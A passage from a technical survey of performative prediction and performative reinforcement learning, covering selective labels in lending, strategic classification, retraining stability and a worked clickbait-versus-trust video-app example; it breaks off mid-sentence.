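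One prediction gives every area a value of 1, which is too low by 2 for the centre and too high by 1 for each of the two empty areas. The ranger spreads the patrols evenly, the poachers go to the centre, and the payoff is 3(2/9 − 1) = −2.33. Another prediction is much less accurate, giving the centre a value of 9 and every other area 0. But the ranger now patrols the centre more than half the time, so the poachers go to an area worth 1 and the payoff is at worst −1.

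Handina and colleagues also give an example in which a false prediction is better than a true one, but the players in that example settle into a Nash equilibrium. The ranger, by contrast, commits to a plan first and anticipates the response, so a perfect prediction would lead to the best possible plan.

One study compared ordinary training with a method that also selects models by the payoff of the resulting plan. With GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park, the new method's average error was about four times as large (0.458 against 0.110), but its average payoff was much better (−0.17 against −0.83). In a similar game based on passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations, the new method improved the payoff from −13.6 to −12.6. The attackers in both games were simulated and responded perfectly, so the difference might be smaller with real poachers, who have less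 information.

### When to retrain

In the earlier slow-adaptation example, the lender raised its cutoff from 0.55 to 0.60, and in each round half of those who hadn't yet adapted did so. Retraining too early can reverse such a change. Applicants with scores between 0.55 and 0.60 who haven't heard about the new cutoff see no reason to raise their scores. They are good risks, so returning to 0.55 looks better in the lender's data. If the lender also learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, the apparent gain per applicant from returning is 0.0075 times the share who haven't heard.

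After one round, this apparent gain is about 0.0038, and retraining would undo the improvement. After three rounds, it is 0.0009, so a lender that ignores gains below 0.001 could safely retrain from then on. But if a fifth of applicants have no contacts to learn from, the apparent gain never falls below 0.0015. Waiting doesn't help in that case, but announcing the new cutoff would.

Waiting can also make matters worse. Liu and colleagues describe an employer that loses more from an unqualified hire than it gains from a qualified one. It must use one rule for two groups whose ideal rules differ, and its best choice is always the ideal rule for the group with fewer qualified people. Suppose 60% of each group are qualified when the employer uses that group's ideal rule, and 40% when it uses the other group's. If everyone responds before the employer retrains, the group with fewer qualified people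 changes each time, so the employer keeps switching between the two rules.

Now suppose people decide only once whether to qualify, and newcomers replace a tenth of each group per round. If the employer retrains every round, the two rates come within one percentage point of 50% after six rounds and stay there, although the rule keeps switching. If the employer waits to retrain until newcomers have replaced almost everyone, the rates swing between 40% and 60% again.

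## Can a system learn when its decisions determine which data it sees?

In the earlier examples, the lender unrealistically learned whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it refused. A real lender learns this only about the people it lends to. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when an institution observes them only for people who received a certain decision. Courts have the same problem with bail, since a judge can find out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only by releasing that person. Hospitals learn diagnoses only for the patients they test.

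### A mistake that leaves no trace

Suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 0.70. As before, applicants raise their scores by up to 0.1 to reach it, and the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. Everyone with a true score of at least 0.60 gets a loan, and the lender earns 0.24 per applicant, compared with 0.25 at the best cutoff of 0.60. The lender misses the profit from applicants with true scores between 0.50 and 0.60, who would repay 55% of the time. It refuses them all, so its records contain no evidence that they are good risks.

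The table compares a lender that sees every outcome with one that sees only its borrowers' outcomes. The second lender lowers its cutoff only if its records show that doing so would be profitable.

| Cutoff | Repayment rate of borrowers | Earnings per applicant | Next cutoff, all outcomes seen | Next cutoff, only borrowers' outcomes seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
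| 0.60 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With selective labels, every cutoff from 0.55 upwards looks stable. As the lender raises its cutoff further above 0.60, its repayment rate improves but its earnings fall. A cutoff that is too low is easy to notice, because the lender sees its borrowers default.

The lender could make test loans to people it would normally refuse. It would need about 380 loans to estimate the repayment rate of applicants with scores between 0.50 and 0.60 to within five percentage points. These loans would earn a small profit, but the same test on people with scores between 0.40 and 0.50 would lose money, and the lender doesn't know in advance which group would be profitable.

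Test loans also solve only part of the problem. If their results lead the lender to lower its cutoff to 0.50, bad risks will move up to that cutoff as before, and the lender will again earn 0.24.

### Retraining on accepted applicants

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that selective labels can mislead retraining even when nobody reacts to the model. In their example, everyone would repay a loan. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model has a single weight θ between 0 and a maximum B, and it predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least one half, so everyone gets a loan if θ = 0, but only applicants with x = +1 get one if θ is positive.

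The model's error is its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, because a larger θ improves predictions for 10% of people and worsens them for 90%. But a lender that starts with a positive θ gets data only on applicants with x = +1. They all repay, so a larger θ always fits better, and the next model has θ = B. From then on, the lender refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

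B can be arbitrarily large, so retraining can end arbitrarily far from the stable model. If B = 3, the model gives the refused applicants a 5% chance of repaying. Its average log loss on the whole population is 2.75, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0.

The example is extreme partly because its model can't predict that everyone will repay. Adding a constant to the model would allow that prediction, but the lender's data still wouldn't determine what to predict for people with x = −1.

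### Allowing for the worst among refused applicants

The lender does see the features of the people it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues use them to guard against the worst outcomes that are still plausible. Suppose a prediction would have loss ℓ₁ if a refused applicant repaid and ℓ₀ if the applicant defaulted. If α is the unknown chance of repayment, the expected loss is

ℓ₀ + αΔ, where Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀.

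If the lender knows only that α lies between l and u, the worst case must be at one of these two ends, because the formula is a straight line in α. The method uses a smooth upper bound on that worst case:

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

The method uses actual outcomes for accepted applicants. If the lender knows nothing about a refused applicant, the chance of repayment could be anywhere from l = 0 to u = 1, and the loss for that applicant is lowest when the model predicts 50%. If the chance of repayment lies between 10% and 30%, the loss is lowest at a prediction of about 21%.

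The lender can obtain l and u from similar people it has accepted, if it knows how quickly the chance of repayment can change with the features. Suppose this chance changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between two people's features, and one kind of borrower repays 60% of the time. Someone half a unit away then has between a 52.5% and a 67.5% chance of repaying. The range narrows as successive models accept more kinds of people.

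This calculation assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to repay no matter which model the lender uses. Gaming violates this assumption. Applicants who show a score of exactly 0.70 repay 65% of the time if the cutoff is 0.70, but 70% of the time if it is 0.55. An extended version of the method therefore widens the range according to how much the model has changed.

Valdrighi and colleagues also bound how far their method can end from the stable model that complete data would lead to. Let κ be the largest difference that the missing outcomes can make in one round of retraining. For a standard logistic model whose features have length at most R,

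κ ≤ (R/γ) × the average of u − l over all applicants, counting accepted applicants as 0,

where γ is the curvature of the loss. Under the conditions of the retraining theorem, each round multiplies the remaining distance by η = εβ/γ, which is below 1, and the missing outcomes add at most κ. These additions sum to at most κ + ηκ + η²κ + …, so the final distance is at most

κ/(1 − η).

For example, suppose R/γ = 1, η = 0.5, and the lender refuses 40% of applicants. If each range is 0.1 wide, the final distance is at most 0.08. If the lender knows nothing about refused applicants, the bound rises to 0.8. The proof shows that the method stays within the bound, but not that it settles on one model.

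### What the lending simulation tested

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The lender approved people whose predicted chance of repaying was at least one half, and a penalty discouraged differences between the average scores of black and white applicants. After the last round, the method's model was 0.212 away from the stable model that a lender with complete data reached. For refused applicants, the lower and upper limits on the chance of repayment averaged about 0.16 and 0.24.

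The comparison methods ended further away. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds was almost the same as using only the latest round, since the extra data came from similar people. Another method gives more weight to the outcomes of people who were unlikely to be accepted. It diverged, probably because people below a strict cutoff have no chance of acceptance.

The researchers supplied the method with the true limit on how quickly repayment chances change, which a lender can't learn from accepted applicants alone. Setting this limit 50% too high increased the distance to 0.282, and setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159. An estimate based on 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was nearly twice the true value and gave a distance of 0.363. The performative risk stayed within about 0.001 of 0.336 in every case, so large differences in distance hardly affected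 the model's predictions.

The simulation also provides little evidence about reactions to decisions. Applicants' credit scores rose or fell by an amount that depended smoothly on their predicted chance of repayment, even for applicants below the cutoff. The decision affected only whose outcomes the lender saw. Valdrighi and colleagues note that a reaction to the yes-or-no decision itself could violate the sensitivity condition that their guarantee depends on.

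### Learning from applicants who had no reason to cheat

Selective labels are harder to use when people respond strategically, because people change their features to join the group whose outcomes the lender sees. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) addresses both problems. The title refers to a task in which you learn whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

In their model, applicants arrive one at a time, know the current rule, and can change their features by at most a distance δ. The lender's average return from a loan is a weighted sum of the applicant's true features, with unknown weights. The lender learns as follows:

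1. It approves the first few applicants regardless of their features, so they have no reason to change anything.
2. It estimates the weights from their outcomes and works out the break-even score. It then raises the cutoff above that score by the most that anyone can gain by changing their features.
3. It approves everyone who reaches the cutoff, but updates its estimate only with people who are strictly above it.

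People who change their features stop exactly at the cutoff, so anyone above it must be showing their true features. Harris and colleagues call these cases clean. If the lender also used people at the cutoff, its estimate could stay wrong no matter how much data it collected.

This method would let the lender whose cutoff is 0.70 find the best cutoff without making any test loans. Borrowers with scores above 0.70 are honest, and their repayment rates equal their scores. A straight line through these rates falls to 50% at a score of 0.50. Adding the 0.1 by which applicants can raise their scores gives the best cutoff, 0.60. The method works here only because repayment rates follow the same line below 0.70, and the lender could not tell if they dropped sharply there instead.

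Harris and colleagues measure success by regret, the total earnings lost compared with the fixed rule that would be best if everyone showed their true features. With T applicants, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average loss per applicant falls to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many applicants.

But clean cases become rare when there are many features. Suppose applicants' true features are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, half of the applicants are worth accepting, and each can move by 0.5. Then a quarter of applicants are clean with three features, but only about 1% are with 20.

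The lender can avoid this problem by approving everyone for a while, fitting a rule to the results and then keeping that rule. Regret then grows with T^(2/3), which is faster than √T, but this approach may still do better when there are many features and few applicants. In the running example, approving everyone earns nothing on average, so each applicant in this period adds 0.25 to regret.

These results require applicants to be a random and varied sample. If applicants can arrive in the worst possible order, the guarantee for a different algorithm grows with T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, and ignoring constants, even a million applicants would reduce the guaranteed average loss per applicant only by about half. *Online Strategic Classification with Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) keeps the √T rate when outcomes are noisy and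 visible only for accepted people, and proves that its rules converge to the best one.

### Ruling out models without trying them

Harris and colleagues assume a particular form of gaming, but an institution that doesn't know how people will react may have to try several models. If it learns only how well each one performed, it faces a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must play slot machines to find the best one.

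Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a deployment usually reveals more than one number. The institution sees the whole resulting population, so it can calculate how any other model would have performed on the same people. The other model would have changed the population, but the sensitivity condition limits by how much. If the population moves by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of movement in the data, then

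|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ L_z ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Suppose a deployed model has a loss of 0.30, and another model at a distance of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.45 on the same data. If L_zε = 0.1, the other model's true performative risk is between 0.40 and 0.50, so the institution can rule it out without deploying it.

An ordinary bandit method would use only the deployed model's loss and how quickly performative risk can change between models. This rate also includes the parameters' direct effect on the loss. If that effect is at most 1 per unit of distance, the other model's risk could be anywhere up to 0.85, so the method couldn't rule that model out.

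The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues keeps such bounds for all models and deploys only those that might still be the best. After T deployments, its regret is at most of the order of

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d measures how many models are nearly optimal, and is at most the number of parameters. The second term disappears if people don't react, and the bound doesn't depend on how irregularly the loss varies with the model's parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if d = 2 and T = 10,000, the bound is 1,100 when L_zε = 1 and 200 when L_zε = 0.01.

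T is the number of deployments, not the number of people. A website that changes its model every hour would take 14 months to reach 10,000 deployments, while a lender that changes its model every week would take 192 years.

Selective labels break the method's main premise, because calculating how another model would have performed requires outcomes for everyone in the population, including the people the institution refused. If it refuses 60% of applicants and each loss can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the missing outcomes alone make the average loss uncertain by up to 0.6. In the example above, the reaction added only 0.05 of uncertainty in each direction.

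A lender that cares about profit can still use its records to evaluate any stricter rule, because that rule would only turn away some of its current borrowers, and a refusal always earns 0. The lender can therefore learn about cutoffs higher than its own, but not lower ones. It would still need a different bound on people's reaction, because its profit jumps at the cutoff.

Trying out a poor model does more harm when it decides about more people, so Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, count regret per person instead of per deployment. They consider cases where performative risk is an irregular function of the model's parameters but a convex function of the resulting population. Their algorithm chooses a target population, searches for a model that produces it, and then improves the target. With N people, regret grows as N^(5/6), compared with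 √N in the easier case where the risk is convex in the model's parameters.

### Assuming a form for the reaction

An institution can learn faster if it makes a rough assumption about how people react. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) describes a general procedure. The institution deploys randomly chosen models and records the results. It then fits a formula for the reaction, for example by estimating how far people can change their features, and uses the formula to calculate the best model without further deployments.

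The formula will usually be wrong to some extent. Lin and Zrnic prove that

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

Excess risk is how much worse the chosen model is than the true optimum. Misspecification error is the largest error that would remain in the formula's estimate of any model's performative risk with unlimited data. Statistical error comes from having only n observations and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Jagadeesan and colleagues' method has no misspecification error, but its excess risk shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is now the number of parameters.

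Ignoring constants, with nine parameters, 10,000 observations reduce the first rate to 0.01 but the second only to about 0.40. Reducing the second to 0.10 would take ten billion observations. A formula with a moderate error can therefore be the better choice for any realistic amount of data, although more data would not remove that error.

Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a single forecast θ between 0 and 1 that affects the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², but the forecaster assumes that it is 0.5 + βθ. With enough random trials, the estimate of β approaches 0.325, and the forecaster chooses θ ≈ 0.96. The average squared error is then 0.117, compared with 0.100 at the true optimum, θ = 1. Repeated retraining would settle at θ ≈ 0.74, with an error of 0.194. The wrong formula still achieves most of the possible improvement over retraining because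 it correctly captures that higher forecasts make the event more likely.

When applicants move to a cutoff, Lin and Zrnic suggest using the number who end up there to estimate how far people can move. The lender would see 10% of applicants at exactly 0.70. If it knows that scores were evenly spread before anyone reacted, it can conclude that people can raise their scores by 0.1. This estimate needs no repayment data, so selective labels don't affect it. But *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* reported no spike at a common cutoff in real US credit scores. Without a spike, this method would imply that nobody reacts, even if many people do but fall short of the cutoff or go past it.

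Lin and Zrnic also ran simulations with a deliberately wrong assumption about how hard it is for people to change their features. Their procedure quickly reached a model somewhat worse than the optimum, while a search without a formula improved slowly. They warn that a crude formula may misrepresent some demographic groups, which an average error wouldn't reveal. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the calculated optimum and the true one, provided that performative risk is strongly convex under either the true reaction or the assumed one.

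### Can a trial predict a wider rollout?

Institutions often test a model on some people before using it on everyone. A job centre in Bavaria might try out a model that predicts who will stay unemployed, and the rest of Germany might then adopt it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask how much worse the model could perform nationally than in the trial if people react to it in both.

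Their bounds depend on the number of people in the sample, n, and the largest number whose data change in any round, m. If a model trained on this changing sample is used on a population that has not reacted, its excess risk has three sources:

- The original sample may not represent the population. This error shrinks as n grows.
- The model may fit chance patterns in the sample. This error also shrinks as n grows, but it is larger for more flexible models.
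- The sample has changed in response to predictions. This error grows with m/n, and it doesn't disappear in a larger sample if the same share of people react.

Repeated retraining can amplify the third source. How much depends on a number r, which combines how strongly people react with how strongly the retrained model depends on its data. Ten rounds of reaction multiply this source by at most 4.5 if r = 0.8, 10 if r = 1 and 26 if r = 1.2.

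Rodemann and colleagues therefore get the strongest guarantee for the first model, the one trained before anyone reacted. Later rounds are still useful because they show how many people react, which helps to predict the reaction to a wider rollout. The stronger guarantee doesn't prove that the first model is the best, because the bounds allow for the population reacting in the opposite way to the sample. If the two react alike, a retrained model may well do better.

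### The German job-seeker study

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their bounds with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, which describe people by 28 features such as education and work history. They selected 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. They calculated with 95% confidence that a model retrained on the changed data would have a log loss at most 0.3 higher in the population than in its training data.

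The limited sample size accounts for only 0.01 of this 0.3, and the 3% of people who changed account for the other 0.29. The total is a weak guarantee, since predicting 50% for everyone has a log loss of only 0.69. The example also doesn't measure a real performative effect, because the records don't contain any model's predictions. The researchers instead treated the changes as if a model had caused them by assigning people to job training.

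In a second test, with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated the assignments. They gave training to between 1% and 50% of the people, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone trained found a job. The bound on the model's error grew as more people received training, which illustrates the trade-off the paper describes between changing a population and learning from it.

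This trade-off is a weak reason to train fewer people. A job centre wants people to find work, so it can accept less reliable predictions if the training succeeds. The bounds are also pessimistic because they assume almost nothing about how people react. A real job centre knows whom it trained, and if it records these decisions and assigns some places at random, it can use the changes it causes as evidence of how well training works.

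### When the world changes as well

Even without its own influence, an institution would see its population change because of recessions, new laws or the seasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the population in round t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Here D(θ) is the part that reacts to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for other reasons, and αₜ is Pₜ's share. If α is constant, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ, instead of εβ/γ. When εβ/γ = 1.2, the original theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. But if a quarter of the population doesn't react, the factor falls to 0.9, and retraining converges as long as Pₜ stays the same.

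When people react to a cutoff, an unresponsive group can instead keep retraining from settling down, as it did in the earlier lending example. Lee and Zrnic's result doesn't apply there because it requires the same smooth reaction and curved loss as the original theorem.

When outside conditions keep changing, the stable model moves too. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining is at most proportional to the sum of the initial distance from the stable model and the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well if conditions change slowly, but it can always lag behind the stable model if they change quickly.

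That guarantee assumes the institution sees everyone's outcomes. Suppose an economic recovery makes people with scores of 0.45 as likely to repay as people with scores of 0.55 used to be. A lender with a strict cutoff may notice that its borrowers repay more often, but it can't tell from their records whether the people it refuses have improved as much.

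## What is known about systems that act repeatedly in an environment that adapts to them?

A lender usually decides about an applicant once, but a video app or a chatbot makes many decisions about the same person, and each one can affect what happens next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes a state, such as whether a user is interested or bored, chooses an action, such as which title to put on a video, and receives a reward. Transition probabilities then determine the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ (which earlier stood for the curvature of a loss) is below 1. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total.

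Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a good policy from experience. Ordinarily, actions change the state but not the rules of the environment, so the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each next state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies the case where these rules depend on the deployed policy. Deploying policy φ produces an environment M(φ) with its own rewards and transition probabilities, and V(π, M(φ)) is the value of policy π in that environment. As with one-shot decision rules, π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in M(π), and performatively optimal if it maximizes V(π, M(π)).

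### An app that loses its users' trust

Suppose a video app can use plain titles or clickbait. It earns 8 cents from an interested visitor and nothing from a bored one, and clickbait adds 2 cents in either case. The probability that the visitor will be interested next time is m after a plain title and m − 0.1 after clickbait.

If m were fixed, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process with two states and two actions. But users also learn what to expect from the app, so m ranges from 0.9 if it always uses plain titles to 0.5 if it always uses clickbait. Between these extremes, m falls linearly with the average probability of clickbait across the two states.

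With plain titles only, the first visit, from an interested user, earns 8 cents. Each later visit earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 cents on average. With γ = 0.9, the later visits have a total weight of 9, so the value is 8 + 9 × 7.2 = 72.8 cents. The table gives the other values, calculated the same way.

| Policy | Value if users expect plain titles (m = 0.9) | Value if users expect clickbait (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
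| Always plain | 72.8 | 44.0 |
| Always clickbait | 85.6 | 56.8 |

Once users have adapted, the app earns 72.8 with plain titles and 56.8 with clickbait. Always using plain titles is the optimal policy, even among policies that mix the two. But it isn't stable, because clickbait appears to be worth 85.6 on the data collected under plain titles. If the app retrains on that data and switches to clickbait, users lose trust and the value falls to 56.8. On the data collected after the switch, returning to plain titles appears to lower the value further, to 44.

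Always using clickbait is the only stable policy because, whatever users expect, clickbait adds 2 cents now and costs only 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.72 cents in later earnings. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for this cost, but not for the fall in m from 0.9 to 0.5, which happens only when the app changes its policy. If the developers recorded trust as part of the state and observed it for long enough, ordinary methods could learn this effect too. So whether an effect counts as performative depends partly on what the model includes in the state.

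A stable policy can differ from the optimal one even with a single state. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always taking b is stable and earns ½ per step, but taking b only three quarters of the time earns an average of ½ + ε/8.

### Why retraining needs a penalty

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the system takes action a in state s. A policy's value is the sum of d times the reward over all states and actions, so it is linear in d. When the app always uses plain titles, d is 9.1 for interested visitors and 0.9 for bored ones, and the value is 9.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 72.8. The transition probabilities determine which occupancy measures are possible, since the system can be in a state only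 as often as it starts or arrives there.

Occupancy measures make it possible to prove that a stable solution exists. A blend of two optimal policies may not be optimal, for example if each acts badly in states that only the other one reaches. But an average of two optimal occupancy measures is always optimal, and the fixed-point theorem behind the proof requires this property. The proof also requires the rewards r and transition probabilities P to change gradually:

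‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖.

Retraining may still fail to find the stable solution, because the value is linear in d. As with the founding paper's linear loss, a small change can make the best choice jump from one extreme to another. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the value. This regularisation adds the missing curvature and favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. With S states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

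λ > λ₀ = 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

It comes within a distance δ of that solution after at most

2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ)))/(1 − λ₀/λ)

rounds. For example, if γ = 0.9 and λ = 2λ₀, 31 rounds are enough to come within 0.01.

The proof is harder than the one for predictive models because the set of possible occupancy measures changes whenever the transition probabilities do. Mandal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by working with the dual problem, which replaces the constraints with a multiplier for each state.

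The required penalty can be far larger than the total reward. Suppose there are two states and two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and only the rewards react, with ε_r = 0.01. Then λ₀ is about 6,800. The total reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 85,000 for every policy. The best penalised policy therefore spreads its visits as evenly as possible, and the rewards have almost no effect on it.

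The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in some of the paper's simulations a λ of 1 was enough. Mandal and colleagues also prove that when reactions are weak, the penalised solution is nearly stable and nearly optimal for the original problem. But their bound on how far it is from being stable grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million when γ = 0.9.

### Learning from the system's own visits

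The theorem assumes that the system has access to the new rewards and transition probabilities after each deployment. In practice, it has to estimate them from the states it visits and the actions it takes. This resembles the selective labels problem, since an app that never uses clickbait has no data on how clickbait would perform.

Mandal and colleagues require the deployed policy to overlap with the policy that would be best in the environment the deployed policy creates. For every state and action, the best policy's occupancy may be at most B times the deployed policy's. If the app uses clickbait 5% of the time, the best policy in the resulting environment, without a penalty, would be to always use clickbait. That policy would show clickbait to bored visitors about 35 times as often, so B must be at least 35. The number of observations required per round is proportional to B²/δ⁴, so halving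 the distance δ takes 16 times as much data.

The experiments used a grid world, a simulated board on which an actor moves from a start to a goal. A learning agent chose the direction of each move, and follower agents could override it for a small penalty. The followers' response to the learner's policy therefore changed the learner's environment. A parameter β set how strongly the followers favored better actions, from choosing them only somewhat more often at low values to almost always choosing the best one at high values.

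With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when β was 200. With β = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough. These results fit the theory that abrupt reactions hinder convergence and a stronger penalty helps. When the learner had to estimate the environment from samples, more data brought it closer to the stable solution. But the followers were programs that responded by a fixed formula, and convergence doesn't show that the final policy was good.

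### Larger, slower and shared environments

A real recommender has too many possible states to visit them all. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, describe each state-action pair by D numerical features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. If other constants stay fixed, the data needed per round don't depend on the number of states but grow as D⁵, so doubling the number of features requires 32 times as much data.

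This result is stricter in other respects, since the features must distinguish between different occupancy measures. The transition probabilities must also react only weakly to the policy, because no penalty, however large, can make up for a strong reaction. Mandal and Radanović apply the framework to games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as long as the follower's response is smooth.

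Environments may also take time to react. After the video app switches to clickbait, for example, users might lose trust over several months, and until then the switch would look like a success. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the rewards and transition probabilities depend on their previous values as well as on the current policy. They compare three approaches:

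- retraining after every round
- keeping each policy for several rounds and retraining on data from the last one
- keeping each policy for several rounds and retraining on data from all of them, with more from recent rounds.

In the main experiments, the third approach kept each policy for three rounds, taking about 30% of its data from the first, 33% from the second and 37% from the third. It was the fastest method to settle in a grid world where the follower moved either 50% or 15% of the way to its new response in each round, partly because it used more data each time it retrained. Rank and colleagues measured how far each policy was from the average of the last ten in the same run, which shows how quickly a method settled but not how good its final policy was.

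Several learning systems can also share an environment. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study games in which a single function, the potential, captures how much any one agent gains by changing its own policy. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the environment and the other agents' policies stay the same. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists if the environment reacts gradually. This equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent also accounts for how the environment would react to its change. The difference between the two disappears as the reactions weaken.

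Sahitaj and colleagues also show that agents can approach a stable equilibrium when each improves its own policy independently. In simulated games about congestion and keeping a safe distance, the environment's reactions affected some learning methods much more than others.

### Searching for the optimal policy

All of these methods look for stable policies, so they would lead the video app to clickbait. To find the optimal policy, an algorithm has to account for how the environment will react to a change of policy.

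Suppose the app uses clickbait half the time in both states, which gives a value of 64.8. If m stayed the same, using more clickbait would raise the value at a rate of 12.8 per unit, where one unit is the change from no clickbait to only clickbait. But the loss of trust lowers the value at a rate of 28.8. The overall rate is 12.8 − 28.8 = −16, so the app should use less clickbait. Ordinary retraining takes only the 12.8 into account.

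*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) estimates the overall rate by trying pairs of slightly different policies. The app could use clickbait 45% of the time, wait for users to adapt, and then repeat this at 55%. The values would be 65.6 and 64.0, again giving a rate of −16. The algorithm tries many random changes like this and moves the policy in the direction that raises its value. The number of trials needed to come within ε of the optimum grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as many trials.

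This was the first algorithm with a proof that it gets as close as desired to the optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The optimum is for a value that includes a bonus for randomness, and the proof has three main conditions:

- Rewards and transition probabilities react smoothly to the policy, without jumps.
- Every policy visits every state at least a certain share of the time.
- The bonus for randomness is large compared with the environment's reaction.

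The last condition can be impossible to meet. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, no bonus is large enough unless the transition probabilities' sensitivity to the policy is below about 0.0002. In the video app, this sensitivity is about 0.57, so the guarantee does not apply, even though following the overall rate of change would lead the app to the optimal policy from any starting point. Chen and Huang also report that, in a simulation, their algorithm achieved a higher value than retraining.

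*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the overall rate of change. The formula adds the effects of changes in rewards and transition probabilities to the ordinary rate. A system that uses it doesn't need to try pairs of policies, but it needs a model of how the environment reacts.

The paper's guarantee is weaker than its claim to reach optimality suggests. If rewards lie between −R and R, the algorithm provably comes within R/(1 − γ) of the optimum, plus a small error, for one class of environments. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, every value lies between −10 and 10, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 10, which is half the range. For environments in general, the allowed shortfall shrinks to zero only as the environment's reactions to the system also shrink to zero.

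In a grid-world experiment, the algorithm reached a value of about 18 after 1,000 rounds, while two methods that look for stable policies hardly improved. Basu and colleagues describe the grid world as the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning.

### Local and global stability

The guarantees for stable and optimal policies described so far all assume that the environment reacts gradually. Farina and Perdomo avoided this assumption for predictive models by letting the institution choose at random from a mixture of models. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that only part of their result carries over to systems that act repeatedly.

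A special case of the paper's main example shows why. Suppose a system must pass through two doors in a row, choosing left or right each time, and earns a reward only if it gets through both. In environment A, the left doors are safe and the right ones end the attempt. In environment B, the reverse is true. The environment reacts to each policy by becoming whichever of A and B is worse for that policy.

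If the system chooses almost at random at both doors, it succeeds about a quarter of the time. Leaning slightly left brings about environment B, and leaning slightly right brings about environment A, so a mixture of two such policies faces each environment half of the time.

On the data from this mixture, changing the choice at only one door makes no difference. If the system always goes left at the first door, it gets through only in A and then has an even chance at the second door, so it still succeeds a quarter of the time. But if it always goes left at both doors, it succeeds every time in A and never in B, so half the time overall.

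The mixture is almost locally stable because the changes at each door bring no gain on their own. More precisely, local stability weights the possible gain in each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. Global stability compares the mixture with complete alternative policies, which may visit states more or less often.

No mixture is globally stable in this example. "Always left" succeeds in one of the two environments, A and B, and "always right" succeeds in the other, so their success rates average one half in either environment. The deployed policy always faces the environment that is worse for it and succeeds at most a quarter of the time. At least one of the two alternatives would therefore have done at least 25 percentage points better on the mixture's data. Mandal used an AI model, Fable 5, to generate the general version of the example, which has any number of steps.

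Local stability is always achievable, however the environment reacts. The algorithm, a version of an online learning method called Hedge, starts by giving every action in a state the same probability. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of action a in state s by

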